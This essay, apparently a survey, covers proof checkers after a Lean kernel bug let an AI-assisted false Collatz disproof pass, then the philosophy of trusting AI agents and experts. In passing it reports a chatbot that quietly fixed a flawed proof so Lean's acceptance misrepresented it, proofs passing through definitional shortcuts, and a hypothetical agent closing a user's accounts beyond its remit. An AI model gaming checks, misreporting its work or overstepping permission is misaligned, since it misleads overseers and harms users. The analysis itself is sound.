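Four months earlier, two checkers had accepted a false proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" any statement.

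*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains what went wrong. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated flaw, and the disproof exploited both flaws by filling the part the kernel skipped with an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

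John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied a similar problem in 1986 by having students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program separately. They ran each version on a million inputs. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they should fail together only once in a million runs. Most of the 27 were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, far more than independence would predict. People who work separately can still make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem.

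The flaw that lean4lean inherited from the kernel is an extreme case of this. The Collatz disproof is different, because the kernel and nanoda had different flaws. The one-in-a-million figure assumes random inputs, so it means little if someone can search for an input that triggers both flaws. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

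De Moura concludes that independent checking still works as long as people use current versions, since it took two separate bugs to defeat it. But Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, and the bug was in one of these rules. Other proof assistants start from a few simple axioms and construct such definitions from them outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake there can't lead to a false theorem. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that had got past a kernel.

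Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had helped find more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. This is a fair answer to Paulson's second point, although people found these flaws by looking for them, not because a false proof had turned up. His first point still seems right. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the kernel's rules.

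They also added more checkers, and by October Lean came with four besides its own kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own soundness. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

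This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. In practice the circularity is not very worrying, since a flaw in the kernel would matter only if this particular proof happened to exploit it. Every proof also has to rest on some assumptions, because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A more practical danger is a bug in the compiler that builds con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same bug is unlikely to occur in the compilers of both languages.

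*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) objects that checkers only shift trust to complicated software, and that people must also trust the language model that produced the argument. The second claim is mistaken, because a sound kernel rejects a bad step whoever wrote it. Checkers do shift trust, but a few small programs that many people use and attack are much easier to examine than 17 million lines that nobody has read. The same critique warns that AI models now produce so many proofs that most flaws will go unnoticed, which is a good reason to run several checkers on any result that matters. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public collection, and has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

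### Proving the wrong thing

Reading and following a proof usually gives a mathematician certainty that the theorem holds, assurance that it says what people meant, and an understanding of why it is true, but a proof checker provides only the certainty.

Buzzard shows how easily the meaning can go wrong. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

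But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is fairly harmless, because a sound checker will reject every attempted proof of the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone corrected the problem with 0 but wrote n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a proof of just the case n = 3, which mathematicians have known for centuries.

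Such things happen in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. Buzzard looked at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state using Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom proved in Lean in 2026, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, like the one with 0, but no evidence against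 mistakes that make it weaker.

A statement can also match the official wording of a problem and still disappoint people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that the proof seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

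OpenAI published a conventional paper along with the Lean code, and there is a separate dispute about whether the code verifies the paper's argument, as many readers would assume. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity by using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five, which gives a weaker result, and reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that it doesn't show the paper's argument to be correct.

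In a simpler example, a chatbot was given a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a bad proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The chatbot was asked to translate this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who looked only at Lean's verdict would have concluded that the bad proof was correct.

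### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Alpöge admitted that he released the Riemann proof "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had also generated a prose version of more than 250,000 pages for his own amusement. He thought it inappropriate to publish something so unreadable, so he released only the Lean code and promised to do his best to understand the argument and explain it.

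Other people began explaining the proof at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and gives the general idea. The hard part is proving an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. Well-understood methods show that a zero in the wrong place would conflict with that bound. Rubinstein worked with three AI models on a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hard part to 13 hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. Mathematicians were certain of the theorem within a day or two, while an explanation of its hardest step was still unfinished.

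Erasmus and colleagues hold that a valid deduction explains its conclusion however many premises it has. If that were also true in mathematics, the 17 million lines would already explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and there would be little reason to write the guide. The mathematicians' behaviour suggests they want something else from a proof, perhaps to see which ideas are essential to it and where else those ideas might apply.

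Certainty that a proof is correct can also come before understanding and help people reach it. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own. Johan Commelin's team verified the proof in Lean and even simplified it without fully understanding it, according to a Lean presentation (2026). Scholze described Lean as an assistant in navigating the "thick jungle" of the proof.

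### From theorems to programs

People can prove things about a program in the same way if they have a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, argue that no method can determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program satisfies the specification.

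One reason is that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Symons and Horner add an argument that doesn't depend on Turing's. The axioms of arithmetic are true of infinitely many mathematical structures, called models. They say that verifying a program that does arithmetic would require comparing every model of the specification with the models of the program, one at a time, which would take forever.

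The second argument seems weak, because a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. Someone who proves that the sum of two even numbers is even doesn't have to check every pair, and a theorem that follows from a set of axioms holds in every model of them. But Turing's result alone rules out a general method.

Engineers can still prove that particular programs are correct even though no algorithm can settle every question about programs, just as mathematicians prove theorems despite the same limit in mathematics. Engineers also have an advantage over mathematicians because they can rewrite a program to make the proof easier. Symons and Horner conclude that the available methods are practical only for programs with fewer than about ten branches. This is hard to reconcile with their report that engineers have verified circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ possible states.

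It is also hard to reconcile with seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that this code meets its specification. By Symons and Horner's formula, a program of this length would have about 10²⁶² paths, and the proof covers all of them. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write such proofs too. In a project that de Moura describes, an AI rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that compressing any data of less than about a billion bytes and then decompressing it returns the original.

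These proofs guarantee only that a program meets its specification, which may require little. If an engineer proved only that a program can't crash with a memory error, the program could still give wrong answers. Users of zlib want their original data back, but the specification doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a pair of programs that left all data unchanged would also meet it.

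The bank could specify that its ordinary code must grant the loan if the score is 1.5 or more and refuse it otherwise. If the programmer had typed "more than 1.5", an attempt to prove that the program meets this specification would expose the mistake. But if the specification contained the same mistake, the proof would succeed and people who scored exactly 1.5 would still be refused. A proof about the rule also couldn't reveal that the missed payment on our applicant's record was someone else's.

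Fetzer's objection also remains. The seL4 proof originally assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Engineers can prove some assumptions like these. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chain of checks that runs from a specification towards a chip. Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to the design files, and other programs checked that later descriptions of the circuit were equivalent to earlier ones. But even a perfect chain ends in a description, and the machine in the bank's basement may have a loose cable. This is a reason to test the hardware, but hardly a reason to do without the proof, which guards against programming mistakes like the one about 1.5.

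### Why nobody can prove that a model behaves well

An engineer could also prove some things about the bank's scoring model. For example, "a higher income never lowers the score" is a precise claim about inputs and outputs, and for a small network a program could prove or refute it. The result would be useful, but the bank would like a proof that the model behaves well, and it is hard to say what H is in that case.

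Suppose the bank tries to prove that the model refuses only people who would have defaulted. Whether an applicant would have defaulted depends on their future job, health and luck, which are not among the model's inputs, so no analysis of the network could prove the claim. The bank could instead claim that the model's forecasts agree with its past records, which anyone can check, but a model could meet that condition by memorising the records and still be useless for new applicants.

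Good behaviour is even harder to specify for a language model. Whether the model meets a requirement such as "it never deceives the user" depends on what the words mean, what the user already believes and what is true. Nobody knows how to write this as a condition on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Developers often train a model because they can't write down the rule they want it to follow, and for the same reason they usually can't write the specification.

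When a task is hard to do but easy to specify, people can check the result instead of having to trust the system that produced it. Mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis without first proving anything about Claude, because they had an exact statement of the theorem and a kernel could check the proof against it. They could have relied on that check even if Claude had been unreliable or dishonest. The bank has no equally exact statement of what makes a loan decision good, so a kernel would have nothing to check the decision against.

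## Can software be trusted, or only relied on?

No kernel can check a loan decision, so the bank's staff and customers have to depend on a system that may fail. Many philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for this dependence, though most people would use it. The dispute has some practical importance because the European Union has built much of its AI policy around the phrase "trustworthy AI".

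The modern debate started in 1986, when Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* that moral philosophers had almost ignored trust, and asked how it differs from reliance. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, whereas people who trust someone can be betrayed. Baier argues that this is because they depend on the other person's good will, and not only on that person's habits, fears or interests. After a poisoning scare, for example, shoppers may rely on the guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also think he wants no harm to come to his customers.

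Baier also thinks of trusting as entrusting, which means giving another person some discretion over something valuable. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well, because the parents gave him discretion only over the child's care.

This matters more for newer software than for the loan system. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as email and a web browser. Suppose our applicant asks one to get the stranger's missed payment removed from her credit record. It replies that it will send the complaint by Friday and show her bank statements only to the credit agency. If it then closes two of her accounts to tidy her finances, it has gone beyond what she trusted it to do, as in the nursery example.

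### What trust adds to reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out how philosophers disagree about what turns reliance into trust.

For Baier, trust differs from reliance because it depends on the trusted person's goodwill. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trusted person must be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. The scoring model meets neither condition, since it would give our applicant 1.1 however badly she needed the money. It is less clear whether the agent meets them, because her request changes what it does and its messages may express concern for her. But a vending machine also responds to a coin, so responding to a request is poor evidence of goodwill.

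It is also doubtful that trust needs goodwill. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Relying on someone's goodwill is also not enough for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones later gave up her account, worrying that goodwill leaves out too many cases if it means friendly feeling and explains nothing if it means any decent motive.

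Richard Holton argues that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because it also involves treating them as responsible for what they do, which includes being ready to feel betrayed. Our applicant could easily take this attitude to an agent that writes to her in the first person, so Holton's account seems to allow that she trusts it. Critics object that the account doesn't explain when a feeling of betrayal is justified, which is what she would want to know.

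Russell Hardin's account of trust doesn't require warm feelings on either side. Trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to keep their relationship with us. The scoring model has no interests, but the bank does, and they may not include keeping a relationship with an applicant it has just refused. The company that runs the agent wants her to renew her subscription, so it has a reason to serve her well. The encyclopedia objects that a sexist employer might treat women well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He would be reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Likewise, a company might make its agent scrupulously helpful until people depended on it, and then use it to steer them towards its advertisers' loans.

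Katherine Hawley's account is the most favourable to machines. She argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The commitment may be implicit, unwelcome or part of a job, and it doesn't have to be the person's motive. In Hawley's example, her partner might rely on her to cook every night, but he would have no right to feel betrayed if she stopped, because she never committed to it. Her account also explains why distrust is more than a lack of trust. We distrust people when we think they have a commitment but don't expect them to keep it.

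The scoring model has made no commitments, although the bank has made several. The agent's reply looks just like a commitment, and on Hawley's account the motive behind a commitment doesn't matter. It is still an open question whether a program can have a commitment or can only produce the words of one.

Andrew Kirton's objection to Hawley is also relevant to agents. He describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. People may also want an agent to ignore some instructions. Our applicant might feel let down if she mistakenly told the agent to send her statements to the wrong address and it did.

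### The argument that AI cannot be trusted

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted to call the technology itself trustworthy as well as the people behind it. The argument has five steps:

1. People who trust are confident in someone, believe that person competent and are vulnerable to what the person does. They can also be betrayed, and they expect the person to act from goodwill or from a commitment to them.
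2. Without the possibility of betrayal and the expectation about motives, there is only reliance.
3. Acting from goodwill requires feelings, and AI has none. Programmers can make it behave as if it cared, but nothing matters to it.
4. Acting from a commitment requires that others can hold you responsible and blame you, and nobody can properly do this to an AI system.
5. So people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

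Ryan supports the second step with everyday failures. When an elevator is out of order, a computer won't start, or a dog left alone tears up the couch, the owner is disappointed but not betrayed. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined a harder case, in which a self-driving car's robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light although Tavani's wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani felt let down by the robot but conceded that it would be unfair to say it had betrayed him, because its software left it no alternative.

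*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* also concludes that doctors and patients can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. Wood and Rebera go further and argue that machines don't decide, choose or act at all, but only execute processes.

People tend to argue about the third step, but it may not matter much. If a patient can trust a doctor for being professional, or a traveller can trust a stranger to give directions, then trust doesn't depend on the other party's feelings, and the argument has to rest on the fourth step. Ryan's case for that step is largely about consequences. If people held AI systems responsible, companies could escape blame, and a carmaker could deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. This is an excellent reason to hold companies responsible, but it doesn't show that nobody else is, since a bank can be liable for a clerk's mistake while the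 clerk is also at fault.

A better defence is that blame doesn't seem to apply to present systems. A clerk who breaks a promise can feel guilty, make amends or lose the job. Developers can retrain a model that fails, but a mechanic who adjusts a car's brakes isn't holding the car to account, and it is hard to see how retraining differs. An AI agent can write an apology, but it loses nothing by doing so.

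### Trusting a rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that we can trust things that don't have minds. Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors about no longer trusting the ground, and Nguyen takes them literally. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning its reliability.

Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground because there is nothing else to stand on, but they don't trust it, so they test each step. On a pavement, they trust the ground and think about something else. New climbers may know that the rope will hold and still be frightened. They come to trust it only after jumping off on purpose so many times that falling becomes boring.

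Nguyen's answer to the problem of betrayal starts from cases like memory. People feel betrayed when their memory fails, although it has no goodwill and makes no commitments, because they had treated it as a part of themselves and it stopped working as one. Tools can become parts of us in a similar way. People are annoyed when a shelf collapses, but they react much more sharply when a car's steering fails or a phone starts scrolling by itself.

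The credit officer comes to trust the model in Nguyen's sense. In the first month she compares each score with the applicant's file. After a year she reads the score and goes to the next case, although the model hasn't changed. The applicant never comes to trust the model this way, because it plays no part in how she thinks or acts. She may come to trust her agent this way, though, after it has handled a few errands well.

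Ryan could accept nearly all of Nguyen's account and call the attitude unquestioning reliance, since Nguyen doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism or that this kind of trust replaces the kind Baier described. Whether to call it trust seems less important than the danger Nguyen identifies. People can't check everything, so they have to trust some things in this way, but doing so means they stop checking them. Someone who trusts Google Search lets it direct their attention, and Google can change how it works without their noticing. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they build every new device into their lives without considering this danger. An AI agent with access to someone's email deserves at least as much thought, since it can send messages as well as rank them.

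### Trusting the people behind it

A simpler view is that trust in a machine is really trust in people. If I trust a bridge, I trust the people who built it and maintain it.

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, objects that trust in technology can't only be trust in the people who make it. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, but doesn't rely on Honda's employees to fire it, because they don't do that. Since people can only trust someone to do what they could rely on that person to do, the driver can't be trusting the employees to fire the ignition. The objection seems too quick, because the driver can still trust the employees to have built an ignition that fires, and this covers most of what a driver could reasonably complain about.

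Nickel's other, more interesting evidence is how people react to coins and vending machines. People who bet on heads don't get angry at the coin when it lands tails, but they do get annoyed when a vending machine fails to recognise a good coin, because the machine is supposed to recognise it. Nickel thinks they feel entitled to the machine's performance. This attitude is more than a prediction but less than a right against some person. These reactions show that people have the attitude, but Nickel leaves open whether it is ultimately legitimate.

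Nguyen adds two reasons why trust in the makers may not be enough. First, the makers of a machine learning system may not understand it. Second, a climber with an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after years of use, not what the manufacturer intended. The officer has the same question about a scoring model trained three years ago on borrowers in a different economy.

Still, people can make and keep commitments about a system they don't understand. The bank's developers can't promise that every score is right, but they can promise to test the model each quarter and to correct wrong records. Nickel's later chapter, *Trust in engineering*, describes engineers as "standing behind" the things people directly rely on. Ryan similarly argues that eBay's buyers trust the company and its staff and only rely on its algorithms, in reply to philosophers who say that buyers trust the whole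 network of people and programs. This seems right for the loan system. If the bank ignores the refused applicant's complaint about the stranger's missed payment, the bank, rather than the 0.5 in the formula, has wronged her.

### When the system makes the promise

This division is harder to make when the promise comes from the software. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi 2025) surveys the current positions. Some philosophers think that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency and can bear commitments. Others hold that trusting a system means giving it discretion. On that view, which Nickel proposed in 2022, people have expectations of the system, but its designers are obliged to meet them.

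Our applicant's agent meets more of the traditional conditions for trust than the scoring model does. It has discretion, because she didn't tell it what to write. She can tell it what she is counting on, and that can change what it does. It can also decline a task and warn her beforehand. Baier thought this was important for proper trust, because the trusted party should have had a chance to refuse.

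The condition the agent doesn't clearly meet is being able to answer for a failure. If Friday passes and no complaint has gone out, she can ask it why and get an account, which may or may not be accurate, but she can't get compensation from it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When the case reached a Canadian tribunal in 2024, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, holding Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot had said and ordering the airline to pay.

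Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests a middle position for opaque systems in medicine and war. People should at first think of themselves as handlers, as with a working dog, rather than as users. A handler learns what the dog is good at, expects some surprises and remains responsible for what it does. Wood hopes that people will eventually regard such systems as real collaborators. This is hard to reconcile with Wood and Rebera's claim that machines don't act, unless collaborating requires less than acting. The analogy is useful even without that hope, because handlers have a close working bond with an animal that nobody would hold legally liable, and they restrict its freedom until they know how it behaves.

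For now, it seems that our applicant can trust the company to take responsibility for its agent, and can rely on the agent as far as its record justifies. This could change if an agent kept a lasting record of its own, had something to lose, and could compensate people for its failures from its own resources. The fourth step of Ryan's argument would then be much harder to defend, even if the agent felt nothing.

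### What engineers measure

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that something will work as required for a stated time under stated conditions. Trust is harder to measure, and researchers who study it in workplaces and control rooms have needed definitions they can turn into questionnaires and experiments.

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. They held that people judge others by their ability, benevolence and integrity. A researcher can ask credit officers to rate their scoring model on all three. The ratings of ability would be meaningful, but it is unclear what an officer would be rating under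 "benevolence". High ratings would also show only that the officers are willing to depend on the model, not that they should.

In 2004, the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They wanted this attitude to match what the system can do. If the model's forecasts for self-employed and salaried borrowers differ in accuracy, an officer should not be equally confident in both, and a researcher can detect this mismatch by comparing confidence with accuracy. But the definition depends on whose goals count. The model serves the bank's goal of avoiding defaults, and even a perfectly accurate model might not give our applicant the loan, or at least the fair hearing, that she wants.

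Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a user trusts a model to keep a particular contract, such as "a higher income never lowers the score". The trust is warranted only if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. The bank could test this by giving officers a second model that breaks the contract and seeing whether their trust falls. If it doesn't, their trust in the first model was unwarranted too, even though that model can keep the contract.

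This is the most useful of the three definitions for testing software, and it resembles Hawley's, with a contract in place of a commitment. But the model did not agree to the contract; somebody at the bank wrote it and chose what to leave out. If the contract doesn't cover where applicants were born, a model that penalises foreigners can still meet all its terms.

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, whose work Wood recommends, found that people use words for trust in two main ways. Performance trust is about whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust is about whether it is sincere and ethical. People mostly apply performance trust to machines. Wood imagines two military targeting systems, one of which strikes less dependably because it holds back when civilians are near. That system would rate lower on performance and higher on ethics, and a single trust score would hide the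 difference. Ratings of an agent's sincerity need particular care, since a developer could probably raise them by giving the agent a warmer tone.

### "Trustworthy AI" as a policy

The European expert group's 2019 guidelines borrowed a definition of trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. Wood complains that the guidelines don't develop this definition further, and that the EU's AI Act refers to trustworthy AI without analysing trust.

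O'Neill's work gives a good test for such policies. She has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the rest, rather than more trust, because people also trust swindlers. Suppose 1,000 people borrow from banks, half from banks with sound systems and half from banks with bad ones. If half of each group trust their bank's system, 250 people rightly trust it and 250 rightly don't. If an advertising campaign then raises trust to 90 percent in both groups, 450 people rightly trust their bank's system and 50 rightly don't. The number who are right is still 500, but the number who trust a bad system has risen from 250 to 450.

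The guidelines partly pass this test. Under them, AI should be "demonstrably worthy of trust", which puts the burden on developers to provide evidence. They do less well where they equate trust with willingness to depend on a system, since advertising can produce that willingness. The AI Act also lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes. Whether that uptake is good or bad depends on whether the label "trustworthy" is accurate.

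In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) describe a dilemma about what the label "trustworthy AI" could mean. If trust is only a matter of evidence about performance, the label seems to mean no more than "reliable AI". If trust requires goodwill, critics say the label is a category mistake. They defend the notion nonetheless. The least troublesome reading is that the label describes an arrangement in which a system is reliable for a stated purpose and identifiable people have committed to keeping it so. Ryan, who accepted from the start that people can trust the developers and organisations behind AI, should have no objection to this reading.

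Even on this reading, one label for a whole system is too general for O'Neill's purpose. An officer who sees "trustworthy" on the screen still doesn't know that the model performs much worse with self-employed people, and our applicant still doesn't know who at the bank will remove a stranger's missed payment from her record.

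## Can a machine be believed as an expert or a witness is believed?

Suppose our applicant's AI agent tells her that the credit agency must answer her complaint within 30 days. She knows no credit law, so she can't judge whether this is true. She would be in much the same position if a lawyer had told her.

### Depending on what others know

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a great many beliefs in a complex society rest on evidence that other people have. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and that relativity is correct without being able to follow the mathematics. Such a belief can still be rational, because a person can have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons for holding it.

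Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who looked through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50. One group then worked for 60 person-years on a third of the analysis. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows the result.

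If science works like this, a result isn't suspect merely because the person who uses it can't follow the work behind it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented on Schliesser's post that relying on a language model involves the same kind of opacity as relying on human experts, and Schliesser agrees. Another commenter objected that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why officials did something, but nobody can yet audit a language model this way.

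Hardwig's account suggests a further difference, because he holds that a chain of people who rely on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain behind the physics paper does, since somebody measured each number. The chain behind the scoring model ends with developers who have evidence that the model usually forecasts correctly, but no reasons for thinking that this applicant would default. The belief that the applicant would default may still be justified if, as externalists hold, a reliable process can justify a belief by itself.

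The agent's claim about the 30 days is different, because a lawyer may well have read the statute and written the rule down. But the agent could also have made the rule up, and its message would look the same. If it gives her a link to the statute, she can check the claim against the text.

Hardwig thinks a layperson should normally defer to an expert unless there are signs that the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. In a 1991 paper he added that scientists have to rely on each other's character, including their honesty, care and sense of the limits of their own knowledge. This last quality can be lacking in AI models. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately". A lawyer who wasn't sure about the 30 days would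 probably say so, and the applicant would know to look it up.

### Goldman's five tests

Hardwig describes a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that people can often learn something about an expert without becoming experts themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their past record. The applicant can apply all five to an AI model, but most work less well than they do for human experts.

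**Arguments.** A layperson usually can't judge an expert's premises. But if one of two experts answers every objection and the other can't, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that smooth, quick replies can come from practice in debating. This warning applies to almost every answer from a language model, because the model can immediately produce a fluent reply to any objection, whether or not the reply is any good. If the applicant asked her agent to argue for 90 days instead of 30, it could probably do that well too. Its arguments help her mainly when they point to something she can check.

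**Agreement.** Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He uses Bayes' rule to show why the followers add nothing. Let H be a claim, X the event that one source asserts it, and Y the event that a second source does. Together they multiply the odds in favour of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second fraction measures what the second source, Y, adds. If Y repeats the first source whether or not H is true, the fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement strengthens the case for H only if Y is less likely to agree with the first source when that source is wrong than when it is right.

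Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 90 right. How much their agreement is worth depends on how many mistakes they share:

| Relation between their mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Half shared | 85 | 5 | 94% |
| Identical | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Models trained on much the same text are unlikely to belong in the top row. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Goldman also points out that a source can add something without being fully independent, for example by examining the first source's reasons and looking for objections to them. So one model that looks up the statute is more useful to the applicant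 than five that answer from memory.

**Credentials.** Goldman treats a degree as a sign that other experts have examined someone and approved. Language models can pass professional exams, but an exam tests only a sample of what a lawyer needs to know. Examiners assume that a person who does well on the sample has learned the rest. That assumption is less safe for a model, which may have seen the questions in training. Goldman also infers that people trained by proven experts probably have comparable expertise. The applicant can't safely make a similar inference from one version of her agent to the next, because retraining can make a model worse at some tasks.

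**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies that publish test results for their own AI models have a similar interest in the outcome. The agent earns no fee, but its developer might earn one from a lender that the agent recommends. Training that rewards answers users like can also give a model something like a bias of its own.

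Goldman thinks an expert's **past record** may be the best evidence of expertise a layperson can get. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something. A good record is even stronger evidence when there are too many possible answers for a lucky guess, as when a doctor chooses among thousands of medicines.

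A track record can be easier to check for a machine than for a human expert. A juror has no chance to investigate an expert witness's record, as Goldman admits, but an engineer can put a thousand old legal questions to a model in an afternoon. Those questions have already been settled, though, often in text that the model learned from, so a good record on them may not carry over to the applicant's unusual complaint. A record is better evidence when the results come in after the model has answered and anyone can recognise them, such as whether a program runs or a borrower repays.

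None of this guarantees an answer when experts disagree. Hardwig says that a layperson should then suspend belief or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is also sceptical of Goldman's approach. If the credit agency's chatbot says 90 days and her own agent says 30, the applicant may have no good way to choose between them. But she can sensibly send the complaint today, whichever is right.

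### Evidence, assurance or instrument reading

The applicant might also wonder what kind of thing the agent's message is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses what reason a hearer has to take a speaker's word, since speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly.

One answer is that testimony is evidence like any other. A statement supports a belief to the extent that statements of that kind, from that source, tend to be true. A language model's output can count as evidence in this sense. If 95 percent of the agent's statements about deadlines are true, each of them is good evidence, whether or not the agent has a mind.

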